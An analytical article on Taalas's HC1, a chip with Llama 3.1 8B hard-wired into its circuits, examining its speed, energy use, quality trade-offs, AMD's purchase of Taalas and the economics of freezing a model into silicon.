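While Etched was backing away from limiting its chip to one model architecture, the Toronto start-up Taalas built a chip that can run only one trained model. Its HC1, unveiled in February 2026, contains the 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta.

A hard-wired model is the closest AI counterpart to a mining chip, because the designer knows nearly the whole calculation in advance. It also avoids reading weights from memory, which slows down a GPU serving a single user, since each weight is built into the circuit that uses it.

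### Eight billion weights in the wiring

Taalas lists the HC1 as an 815 mm² chip with 53 billion transistors, made on TSMC's 6 nm process. It is about the same size as Nvidia's H100 GPU.

The chip stores the weights in a mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the factory sets in the chip's wiring. Ljubisa Bajic, co-founder and chief executive of Taalas, told The Next Platform (2026) that a single transistor can store four bits and do the related multiplication. SRAM, the usual on-chip memory, uses six transistors per bit, so four bits need 24, and the multiplier needs many more.

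Taalas keeps the details of this scheme to itself. One explanation that would fit, though the company hasn't confirmed it, relies on the fact that a 4-bit weight can have only 16 different values:

1. When an input number arrives, one shared circuit multiplies it by all 16 possible values.
2. The 16 products travel along 16 wires, past the thousands of weights that have to multiply the same input.
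3. Each weight is a transistor connected to one of those wires. It passes the right product on to an adder.

The chip would then do 16 multiplications per input instead of thousands, and storing a weight would only mean choosing a wire.

This would also explain why only two of the chip's more than 100 layers differ from one model to another, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026). Bajic says in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that it takes two months to go from receiving a new model to having it in hardware.

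If each weight took one transistor, 8 billion weights would use only about 15% of the HC1's transistors. Most of the rest presumably handle attention, addition and the data that changes from one conversation to the next.

### What the owner can still change

The owner of an HC1 can set the context length, which is how much text the model takes into account. The chip keeps the KV cache for that text in SRAM, and this memory limits the chip more than the weights do. Llama 3.1 8B stores 65,536 numbers in the cache for each token. At 8 bits per number and six transistors per bit, a conversation of 2,000 tokens needs about 6.3 billion transistors, nearly as many as the weights use. Even if every transistor not used for weights were SRAM, only about seven such conversations would fit. The 128,000 tokens that Llama 3.1 can handle on other hardware would need 400 billion transistors.

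The owner can also fine-tune the model with low-rank adapters (LoRAs), which are small sets of additional weights. For an input *x*, a layer with the frozen weights *W* normally calculates *Wx*. With an adapter, it calculates:

output = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*)

*A* and *B* are two thin matrices that the owner can load into SRAM. If *W* is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16 (the narrow side of *A* and *B*) adds only 131,072 numbers, or 0.8%. That is often enough to change a model's style or improve it at a particular task, but it can't turn an old model into a much better new one. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, pointed out that the model in the HC1 dates from July 2024, which made it 19 months old at the chip's launch.

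### Fewer bits, worse answers

The HC1's version of Llama gives worse answers than the original. Taalas shortened the weights to a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, and a 3-bit weight has only eight possible values. Bajic concedes that this causes some loss of quality compared with a GPU. In *Taalas HC1*, kaitchup, a contractor who worked on evaluation and quantization for Taalas, calls the format very aggressive for Llama 3.1 and writes that it "clearly impacts model quality".

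Hard-wiring a model doesn't have to cause this loss. Bajic says the industry had no standard for very short numbers when Taalas started the design, and that the next generation, HC2, will use a standard 4-bit floating-point format. Nvidia's GPUs already support 4-bit numbers, so a buyer could get much the same saving in bits without freezing a model into the chip.

### 17,000 tokens a second against which GPU?

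Taalas measured 16,960 tokens a second for a single user, fast enough to generate a page of text in less than a twentieth of a second.

Taalas and the press have compared the HC1's speed with two very different GPU speeds. CBINEWS reports Taalas's claim that the HC1 is 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, which implies about 232 tokens a second for the H200. ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200* compares it with a newer GPU, which Intelligibberish's *Taalas HC1* (2026) puts at 594 tokens a second. Taalas took the H200 figure from Nvidia and measured the B200's speed itself.

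Both speeds are plausible for a GPU with one user, which normally has to read all the model's weights from memory to produce each token. With 16-bit weights, Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 16 billion bytes. An H200 can read 4.8 trillion bytes a second, which would allow about 300 tokens a second, so 232 is a reasonable result. A B200 can read 8 trillion bytes a second, which would allow only 500 tokens a second. To reach 594, it must have used shorter weights or a shortcut such as predicting several tokens at once.

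So the two baselines probably differ in precision as well as in hardware, and neither seems to use as few bits per weight as the HC1. With 4-bit weights, the B200's memory would allow up to 2,000 tokens a second. At that limit, which no real system would quite reach, the HC1 would be 8.5 times as fast as the B200 instead of 28 times.

A more serious problem is that most operators batch requests instead of using a GPU for one user at a time. Nvidia reported in 2023 that one H200 generated nearly 12,000 tokens a second in total with Llama 2 13B, an older and larger model. If speed is inversely proportional to parameter count, the same GPU would generate about 19,500 tokens a second with an 8-billion-parameter model. That is slightly more than the HC1 generates for its single user.

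With hundreds of requests in a batch, though, each GPU user gets a few dozen tokens a second at most. The HC1 gives one user hundreds of times that speed, which a GPU can't match at any batch size. Bajic argues that this speed matters for coding assistants, which can keep a programmer waiting for minutes, and for AI agents that take many steps in a row. It matters much less for a chatbot, since a few dozen tokens a second is already faster than most people read.

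### Energy per token, counted both ways

The HC1's energy advantage depends even more on the number of users. If the 2.5-kilowatt server Taalas lists holds ten cards, each chip's share is 250 watts, and the HC1 uses 0.0147 joules per token. The table compares this with the energy per token of GPUs at their rated power, 700 watts for the H200 and 1,000 watts for the B200.

| GPU and number of users | Tokens per second | Joules per token | HC1's energy advantage |
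|---|---|---|---|
| H200, one user | 232 | 3.0 | 205× |
| B200, one user | 594 | 1.7 | 114× |
| H200, many users, Llama 2 13B | 12,000 | 0.058 | 4.0× |
| H200, many users, scaled to 8 billion weights | 19,500 | 0.036 | 2.4× |

The same chip's advantage therefore ranges from about 2 times, for a company that wants as many tokens as possible for its electricity bill, to about 200 times, for a company that needs a very fast answer for a single user.

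These figures could be too high or too low. A GPU with one user draws less than its rated power, which would lower the first two ratios, but the HC1's 250 watts include a share of the server, while the GPU figures cover only the GPU. The number of cards per server is also an assumption, and with fewer cards the HC1 would look worse. Taalas claims the HC1 uses a tenth of the power of GPU systems. If that means a tenth of an H200's 700 watts, the HC1 uses only 0.004 joules per token, and even the lowest ratio rises to about 9.

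The HC1 may also be able to serve several users at once. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each token has to go through them in order. If each layer has its own circuits, most of the chip is idle while it works on one user's token, and the idle layers could process other users' tokens. Total output might then be several times 17,000 tokens a second, but the limited SRAM would allow only a handful of conversations at a time.

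For a company with many users, the purchase price could matter more than the energy. Bajic claims that the HC1 system costs a twentieth as much to build as the GPU alternative. It doesn't need stacked memory or liquid cooling, and its chip is made with an older, cheaper 6 nm process. If a finished wafer costs very roughly 20 cents per square millimetre, the silicon for one HC1 would cost about $160, before counting defective chips. If an HC1 and a fully loaded H200 produce similar numbers of tokens, most of the claimed cost advantage would remain with that H200 as the baseline. But Taalas calculated the factor of 20 itself, and it compares building costs rather than purchase prices.

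### How much comes from freezing?

The HC1 differs from a GPU mainly in that its weights are stored on the chip and can't be changed. A programmable chip with enough on-chip memory can also store the weights on the chip but allows them to be changed, so it can serve as a control for the effect of fixing them.

IBM's NorthPole, a research chip made on a 12 nm process, keeps all its weights in on-chip memory, and its owner can load a different model at any time. In 2024, IBM researchers reported on a 16-card NorthPole system running a language model with 3 billion parameters. At the lowest latency the compared GPUs could reach, the system generated 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as they did, even though the GPUs had newer transistors. As with the HC1, the gap is so large partly because GPUs are least energy-efficient at low latency.

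The HC1's equivalent advantage for one user is 114 to 205 times, which is 1.6 to 2.8 times NorthPole's. This comparison gives only a rough idea of what freezing the model into the chip added, because the models and GPUs were different.

A second estimate comes from the two chips' own energy figures. The NorthPole cards drew 672 watts and generated 28,356 tokens a second, or 0.024 joules per token. Because the models differ in size, it is fairer to compare energy per token for each billion parameters, which is about 7.9 millijoules for NorthPole and 1.8 for the HC1. The HC1 is therefore about four times as efficient, partly because its transistors are newer.

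Both estimates suggest that keeping the weights on the chip accounts for most of the energy saved at low latency, and that freezing them adds a factor of perhaps 2 to 4.

Freezing makes a bigger difference to the amount of silicon needed. IBM needed 16 NorthPole chips for 3 billion parameters, while Taalas fitted 8 billion on one HC1, a chip of about the same size. That is 43 times as many parameters per chip. The HC1 has 2.4 times as many transistors as a NorthPole chip (53 billion against 22 billion), so it holds about 18 times as many parameters per transistor. That is in line with the 24 transistors that SRAM needs to store four bits, although IBM's model didn't fill all of NorthPole's memory.

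*Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026), a design study for a very different technology, makes the same distinction. It describes circuits for a small generative model, built from superconducting switches instead of transistors. One version is hard-wired, and the other is programmable, loading its weights once and then keeping them on the chip. The programmable version needs 6.8 to 11 times as much logic, plus storage for the weights, but both versions exchange 21 gigabits a second with the outside world. Freezing the weights therefore saves circuits, while keeping them on the chip reduces external traffic whether or not they are frozen.

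### Programmable rivals on the same Llama model

Two other companies, Cerebras and Groq, run Llama 3.1 8B on programmable chips with the weights in on-chip memory. Their results show how much storing the weights on the chip increases speed.

Cerebras makes a processor the size of a dinner plate. *Cerebras Inference* (Willison, 2024) describes it as 57 times as large as an H100, with 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip, enough for the whole model at 16 bits per weight. The processor generated 1,800 tokens a second for one user in 2024, and later reports give a speed of around 2,000. TechPowerUp quotes Micah Hill-Smith, whose company Artificial Analysis tested the service, as confirming that its answers matched the quality of Meta's original 16-bit model.

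Cerebras was 3 to 9 times as fast per user as the GPUs. The HC1 is 8.5 times as fast as Cerebras and uses one fifty-seventh of the silicon, but its answers are lower in quality. The HC1's speed advantage may come partly from its shorter weights and partly from its ordinary chip size, since signals have much less far to travel. Freezing contributes indirectly to the shorter distance by making the model small enough to fit on a chip of that size.

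Groq's chips also keep the weights in SRAM, but they generate only about 600 tokens a second, the same as Nvidia's B200. Each chip has so little memory that a model has to be spread over many chips, with results passed between them. On-chip memory therefore doesn't guarantee high speed if the model doesn't fit on one chip.

Owners of Cerebras machines can switch to a new model by loading a file, so they can get 2,000 tokens a second from the latest open model without waiting two months for a new chip. The HC1, which is fixed to one model, is worthwhile only for a buyer who needs 8.5 times that speed, or who runs one model at such a scale that the savings from using less silicon cover the cost of the redesign.

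### A thousandfold gain on paper

The projected gains for academic designs are even larger than those for Taalas. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes a system of hard-wired chips for gpt-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The paper estimates that the system would have 5,555 times the throughput of an H100 and 1,047 times its energy efficiency. These numbers come from circuit design and simulation for a 5 nm process, and nobody has made the chips.

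Like Taalas, the designers put the weights in the wiring above the transistors. They calculate that this fits 15 times as many weights into the same area as storing them in the transistor layer would. It also cuts the cost of the masks 112-fold, because the chips in the system differ only in some of their wiring layers and can share most of their masks.

Much of the thousandfold energy gain comes from the choice of baseline. The design's estimated speed is 249,960 tokens a second, 5,555 times the H100's, which puts the H100 at 45 tokens a second. That looks like the speed of a GPU serving one user. If batching raised the H100's output a hundredfold at the same power, the energy advantage would fall from 1,047 times to about 10. That would still be a large gain, and more than the 2 to 4 times estimated for the HC1 against a busy H200. But the HC1 is a real chip, and simulated designs tend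 to lose some of their advantage when they are turned into products.

### How many chips does a large model need?

Llama 3.1 8B is tiny by 2026 standards, so the value of hard-wiring depends on whether it works for much larger models. The HC1 uses about 102 mm² of silicon per billion parameters. The academic design has about the same density, using 13,232 mm² for roughly 120 billion parameters. Bajic told The Next Platform that the HC2 will hold up to 20 billion parameters per chip, which would be about 41 mm² per billion if the chip is the same size.

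The table shows how many chips models of various sizes would need, calculated by dividing each model's parameter count by the number of parameters per chip. The NorthPole column assumes 3 billion parameters per 16 chips, as in IBM's test.

| Parameters | HC1 chips | HC2 chips (planned) | NorthPole chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 | 1 | 43 |
| 70 billion | 9 | 4 | 374 |
| 120 billion | 15 | 6 | 640 |
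| 1 trillion | 125 | 50 | 5,334 |

Bajic said that even models with trillions of parameters would need only a "few tens of chips". At 20 billion parameters per chip, a model with one trillion would need 50, which roughly fits his estimate, but one with two trillion would need 100. A data centre could still manage that many. Models of that size run on dozens of GPUs when the operator wants fast answers, although the hard-wired chips, unlike GPUs, could run only that one model.

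Connecting the chips shouldn't require much bandwidth. If each chip holds a few consecutive layers of the model, it only has to pass a few thousand numbers per token to the next chip. But every token has to go through all the chips in order, so the time per token grows with the size of the model. One user of a trillion-parameter system would therefore get far fewer than 17,000 tokens a second.

Most of the largest models also use only a fraction of their weights for each token. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. A GPU serving one user reads just those 37 billion from memory. A hard-wired system needs silicon for all 671 billion, or 34 HC2 chips, and about 94% of it sits idle for any given token. Sparse models therefore reduce the GPU's main handicap at low batch sizes, which is reading weights from memory, but don't shrink the hard-wired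 system. With many users, different tokens would use different parts of the model and keep more of the silicon busy, if there is enough SRAM for all their conversations.

### AMD buys Taalas

On August 6, 2026, AMD (2026), Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, announced an agreement to buy Taalas. The purchase closed on November 17 for about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on Taalas meeting certain conditions, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). Taalas had spent only $30 million developing its first product, with a team of 24.

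The price shows that AMD takes hard-wired models seriously, though it also covers the engineers, and nearly half of it is conditional. AMD plans to build the technology into its range of AI accelerators and to sell systems that combine it with its Instinct GPUs. It doesn't present the technology as a replacement for GPUs.

The HC1 still appears to be the only hard-wired language-model chip with published speeds. In February, Taalas expected a second HC1, with a mid-sized reasoning model, to reach its lab in the spring, and planned to deploy a leading-edge model on the HC2 in the winter. The HC2 will be the first real test of whether the gain holds for a model too large for one chip.

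## How long must a model stay in use for a frozen chip to pay?

A hard-wired chip saves money only while its owner still wants to use the model built into it. Taalas spent $30 million on its first product, and owners can't load a different model onto its cards. So the size of the workload and the useful life of the model matter as much as the gain in speed or energy.

### The break-even condition

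A new chip pays for itself when the savings over its working life exceed its non-recurring engineering cost (NRE):

yearly computing bill × (1 − 1/gain) × years in use > NRE

The gain here is the factor by which the chip cuts the total cost of ownership (TCO) per unit of work. Xie and colleagues' "two-for-two" rule is this condition for one year of use, with a bill of twice the NRE and a gain of two.

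Khazraee and colleagues illustrate the rule with a hypothetical case in which YouTube spends $30 million a year on transcoding and could develop a chip for $10 million. With a gain of 2, the chip saves $15 million a year and recovers its development cost in eight months. With a gain of 10, it takes about four and a half months, and with a gain of 1,000, four months. A gain of 10 already removes 90% of the bill, so the much larger gains in announcements barely shorten the payback time.

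The operator's annual spending matters more. If it is 100 times the non-recurring engineering (NRE) cost, a 1% saving recovers that cost within a year.

Hard-wiring a language model may reduce the cost per token only modestly. *Hardwired*, in the newsletter aicentral, puts Taalas's claimed cost at 0.75 cents per million tokens, against roughly 2 cents for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs on comparable open models. That makes Taalas's tokens 2.7 times cheaper, a gain far below the 28- or 73-fold speed ratios. At a saving of 1.25 cents per million tokens, recovering $30 million would take 2,400 trillion tokens, or a year of nonstop output from about 4,500 HC1 chips.

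### Cheaper chips on older nodes

Since a huge gain is worth little more than a large one, Khazraee and colleagues suggest accepting a smaller gain in exchange for a lower NRE. An older process node allows this because its masks and licensed circuit blocks cost much less. They modelled three nodes for a deep-learning chip. The table shows each node's gain in TCO over Nvidia's K20X GPU, and the last column shows which node is cheapest for a given total cost of running the work on GPUs. The upper boundary, $2.9 billion, follows from their other figures.

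| Node | NRE | Gain over the K20X | Cheapest for GPU bills of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nm | $3.3 million | 175× | $3 million to $326 million |
| 28 nm | $4.3 million | 397× | $326 million to $2.9 billion |
| 16 nm | $8.6 million | 989× | over $2.9 billion |

Across four tasks, including Bitcoin, Litecoin and video, 16 nm became the best choice only at an average bill of $6.4 billion (geometric mean).

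However, this advice depends on a weak baseline, because the K20X, like the GPU that Google's first TPU beat, has no matrix instructions. If a newer GPU did the same work for a fiftieth of the cost, the three gains would shrink to 3.5, 8 and 20 times. The 16 nm chip would then be the cheapest for any bill over about $57 million. A stronger GPU therefore favors newer nodes, despite their higher design costs, which may be why Taalas used 6 nm for the HC1.

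They also argue, more convincingly, that a low NRE lets an operator replace its chips more often and keep up with changing software. Later versions can also be cheap to design. When the team moved its deep-learning design to the next node without reworking it, the TCO was only about 6% higher than for a chip designed for that node.

### When a general-purpose chip is the better buy

The break-even condition treats the alternative as fixed, but general-purpose chips keep improving. Thompson and Spanuth built a model of the choice. A buyer can get one specialized chip and keep it for *T* years, or spend the same money on a series of general-purpose chips, each better than the last. The specialized chip wins if it does more work in total over those years. If general-purpose chips improve by a factor *r* a year, it must start out faster by at least:

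required speedup = (*r*^*T* − 1) / (*T* × ln *r*)

*T* depends on how many chips the design cost is spread over. Thompson and Spanuth assume a fixed cost of $30 million, a manufacturing cost of $50 per chip and four years of use for each general-purpose chip. They also assume that fixed costs make up half the price of a general-purpose chip. These assumptions give *T* = 2 × (1 + 600,000 / number of chips).

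The table shows the smallest production run that makes specialization worthwhile. The first two columns of results come from the paper and use the rates at which CPU performance per dollar improved in 2008–2013 and 2000–2004. The last column applies the same formula to a threefold yearly improvement.

| Initial speedup | CPUs improve 8% a year | CPUs improve 48% a year | Alternatives improve 3-fold a year |
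|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 15,000 chips | 83,000 chips | 308,000 chips |
| 10× | 27,000 chips | 167,000 chips | 930,000 chips |
| 2× | 81,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips | never |

With a threefold yearly improvement, even an unlimited production run needs a speedup of at least 3.6 times. AI chips cost far more than $50 to make, so they would need smaller production runs. At $1,000 per chip, a tenfold speedup would require about 46,500 chips, compared with 930,000 at $50.

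Thompson and Spanuth use the model to explain why specialized chips became attractive once CPU progress slowed, and they are surely right about the direction of the effect. But the smallest production runs in the model depend on implausibly long service lives. At 27,000 chips, each specialized chip costs as much as 47 years' worth of CPUs, and the formula includes its work over all 47 years. If the chip lasts only five years, the minimum production run rises to about 65,000 chips. The formula also assumes that the algorithm stays useful for the whole period, which was safe to assume for Bitcoin but is a poor assumption for a language model.

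Their basic model also leaves out the cost of rewriting software, which they estimate at about $11 per line, or $1 million for a program of 100,000 lines. Hard-wired AI models largely avoid this cost. According to aicentral, Taalas has one engineer working part-time on software.

### How fast the advantage wears off

A simpler calculation shows when a frozen chip loses its lead. If it starts with a gain *g* and the alternatives improve by a factor *r* a year, the two are level after:

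years = ln *g* / ln *r*

With a gain of 10 and a threefold yearly improvement, that is 2.1 years.

The improvement comes from better hardware and better models. Dally's figure of a 5,000-fold rise in the peak speed of Nvidia's GPUs over 12 years is equivalent to a doubling every year. Part of that rise came from bigger and more expensive packages, so performance per dollar has presumably risen more slowly. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, or 1.8- to 5.3-fold across the range. Combined with a yearly doubling in hardware speed, it gives a nearly sixfold improvement a year.

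Gains in training efficiency don't translate directly into cheaper answers, but the price of answers has fallen even faster than training efficiency has improved. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given test score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. Some of that fall must reflect thinner profit margins and competition for customers, but a threefold improvement is still a cautious assumption for someone who is free to change models.

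| Yearly improvement in the alternatives | Gain of 2.7 | Gain of 10 | Gain of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 2.4 years | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 2× | 1.4 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3× | 0.9 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 0.5 years | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10× | 0.4 years | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 50× | 0.3 years | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |

The time grows with the logarithm of the gain, so each tenfold increase in the gain adds only a fixed amount of time. At a threefold yearly improvement, raising the gain from 10 to 100 adds 2.1 years.

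The frozen chip's savings shrink well before it falls behind, because the alternative gets cheaper every month. After *t* years, the alternative costs 1/*r*^*t* of the original bill, while the frozen chip costs 1/*g* of it. Adding up the difference until it reaches zero gives the most that the chip can save. For a gain of 10 (*g* = 10) and a threefold yearly improvement (*r* = 3), that is 61% of the first year's bill. The simple break-even condition gives 189% over the same 2.1 years.

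Design and manufacturing use up the early part of this period, when the chip's advantage would be largest. The next table assumes a constant workload, a gain of 10 over whatever was available when the design began, and a threefold yearly improvement.

| Delay before first use | Useful time left | Total saving, as a share of the first year's bill | Yearly bill needed to recover $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
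| None | 2.1 years | 61% | $49 million |
| 2 months | 1.9 years | 47% | $63 million |
| 1 year | 1.1 years | 10% | $290 million |
| 19 months | 0.5 years | 2% | $1.7 billion |

A delay of a year halves the useful time but removes five-sixths of the saving.

Nineteen months is the time between the release of Llama 3.1 and the launch of the HC1. The last row understates that chip's advantage, because Taalas measured its gain against GPUs on sale at the launch. The figures therefore already account for progress in GPUs up to then, but not for progress in models. If the computation needed to run a model also halved every eight months, a new model of the same quality would have needed about a fifth as much by February 2026, and a tenfold gain would have been worth about twofold at launch.

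Miners faced a much steeper decline. Taylor calculated that Bitcoin's difficulty had risen an average of 13.7% every two weeks, or about 28-fold a year. A mining machine therefore earned 56.7% of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months and 24.6% in the next three. A customer whose machine arrived six months late missed about four-fifths of its earnings, so large mining companies negotiated to receive the first batches. At a threefold yearly decline, a machine would earn only 24% of its lifetime income in the first three months. An AI chip that arrives a few months late therefore loses a significant share of its income, but a smaller share than a late mining machine did.

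### How long models stay in service

Recent commercial models have stayed in service for between a few months and two years. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it. Anthropic retired the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, after 16 months, and Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, after 22 months. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026, though OpenAI had tried to remove it in August 2025.

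A chip with Claude 3 Opus built in would have had 20 months of use if it had arrived two months after the model, but only three months if it had taken as long as the HC1. The models were in heavy use for less time than these dates suggest, because many customers move to a successor well before the company switches the old model off.

Open models have no retirement date, since anyone with the weights can keep running them. In February 2026, Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova were still serving Llama 3.1 8B, which was then 19 months old. This shows that demand for the model continued, but not how large it was. The model has also become easy to run on ordinary hardware. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* notes that a compressed version runs, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a credit-card-sized hobbyist computer.

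Supporters of hard-wired chips argue that companies often keep using a model after newer ones are released. A company that has fine-tuned a model, built products around its behavior and checked its answers has good reasons to keep it. According to aicentral, such companies stay on one version for months or years. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) adds that people become attached to their models, and cites the complaints when OpenAI moved its users to GPT-5. It names GPT-4.5 as the model they missed, but the best-known protest was about GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored for paying users within days. Neither article has figures on how long companies keep a model.

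If a user won't switch models, a frozen chip competes only with better GPUs and better software for running the same model. Together, these may bring a 1.5 to 2 times improvement each year, so a tenfold gain would last three to six years. A company that uses a small model to sort incoming emails could be in this position if the sorting is already good enough that a more capable model would add nothing.

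But aicentral also suggests that a two-month turnaround could suit companies that update their models every three to six months. That would be expensive, because a GPU can run each new model, while a hard-wired card has to be replaced at every update. Suppose the card costs a twentieth as much to build as the equivalent GPU system, as Taalas claims, and the GPU lasts four years. Replacing the card every year would reduce its cost advantage from 20 times to 5, and replacing it every six months would reduce it to 2.5, before counting the cost of adapting the chip to each model.

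### Can Taalas deliver a new chip in two months?

The case for hard-wired models depends heavily on the two-month turnaround that Bajic claims, because it would leave nearly all of the time a model stays useful for earning back the cost. According to The Next Platform, the turnaround ends with working cards that customers can plug into a server.

The claim is plausible because only two metal layers of the chip change from one model to the next. Taalas could have the factory make the common layers in advance, store the partly finished wafers and complete them when a model arrives. Reusing most of the masks would also make each new version much cheaper than the first chip.

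Taalas has not publicly demonstrated the two-month turnaround. The HC1 came out 19 months after its model, but that period included developing the whole technology, so it isn't a fair test. The second HC1 model would have been a better one, but no speeds for it have been published. AMD (2026) gave no turnaround time when it announced its agreement to buy Taalas. heise online doubted that making custom silicon for each model would pay at scale, and aicentral noted that nobody had yet tested the schedule at production volume.

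The cost of each new version is also unclear. A Taalas executive told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting a customized chip for it in reasonable volumes. If so, the chip for a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $10 million. To pay for itself, the chip would have to save at least that much on running the model. The training cost doesn't affect this comparison, because the developer has already spent that money whether or not anyone builds a chip.

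AI could shorten the design work as well. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* argues that AI agents in chip-design software are making it far cheaper to start a new design, and that AMD was buying the two-month cycle along with the engineers. The possible saving depends on how much of the NRE is design work. In the 16 nm deep-learning chip modelled by Khazraee and colleagues, masks account for $5.7 million of the $8.6 million, so eliminating the cost of design work would have cut the total by at most a third. At 40 nm, where masks cost $1.25 million of $3.3 million, the saving could have been up to 60%. AI agents also can't speed up wafer processing at the factory. Nvidia can use the same tools to design GPUs, which would raise the yearly improvement that a frozen chip has to compete with.

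### The hardware lottery

The calculations so far take the pace of AI research as given, but widespread use of frozen chips could slow it. In the 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. As hardware becomes more specialized, ideas that don't fit it become more expensive to try, so researchers are more likely to stay with existing methods.

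The rise of neural networks shows how hardware can determine which ideas succeed. Thompson and Spanuth describe how interest in them faded in the 1990s because computers were too slow even for modest networks. Neural networks had been around for decades by 2012, when one called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the best conventional program a year earlier. Its designers had trained it on GPUs, chips originally developed for graphics.

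A hard-wired chip would affect research only indirectly, through prices, because nobody can use it to train a new model or test a new architecture. If frozen chips ran today's transformers at a tenth of the cost of GPUs, a new architecture running on GPUs would have to use less than a tenth of the computation to be cheaper. An architecture that was five times as efficient would be a major advance, but customers would still pay twice as much to run it as to run today's transformers on frozen chips. Someone could build a frozen chip for the new architecture too, but only after deciding that it would have enough users to cover the NRE.

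If that discouraged researchers, the alternatives would improve more slowly and existing frozen chips would stay competitive longer. Thompson and Spanuth describe a similar cycle in hardware, in which every customer who leaves general-purpose chips takes away money that would have paid for improving them. AI is a long way from such a cycle. According to aicentral, Meta agreed in February 2026 to a deal for AMD GPUs worth up to an estimated $100 billion over several years, more than 3,000 times what Taalas had spent on its first chip.
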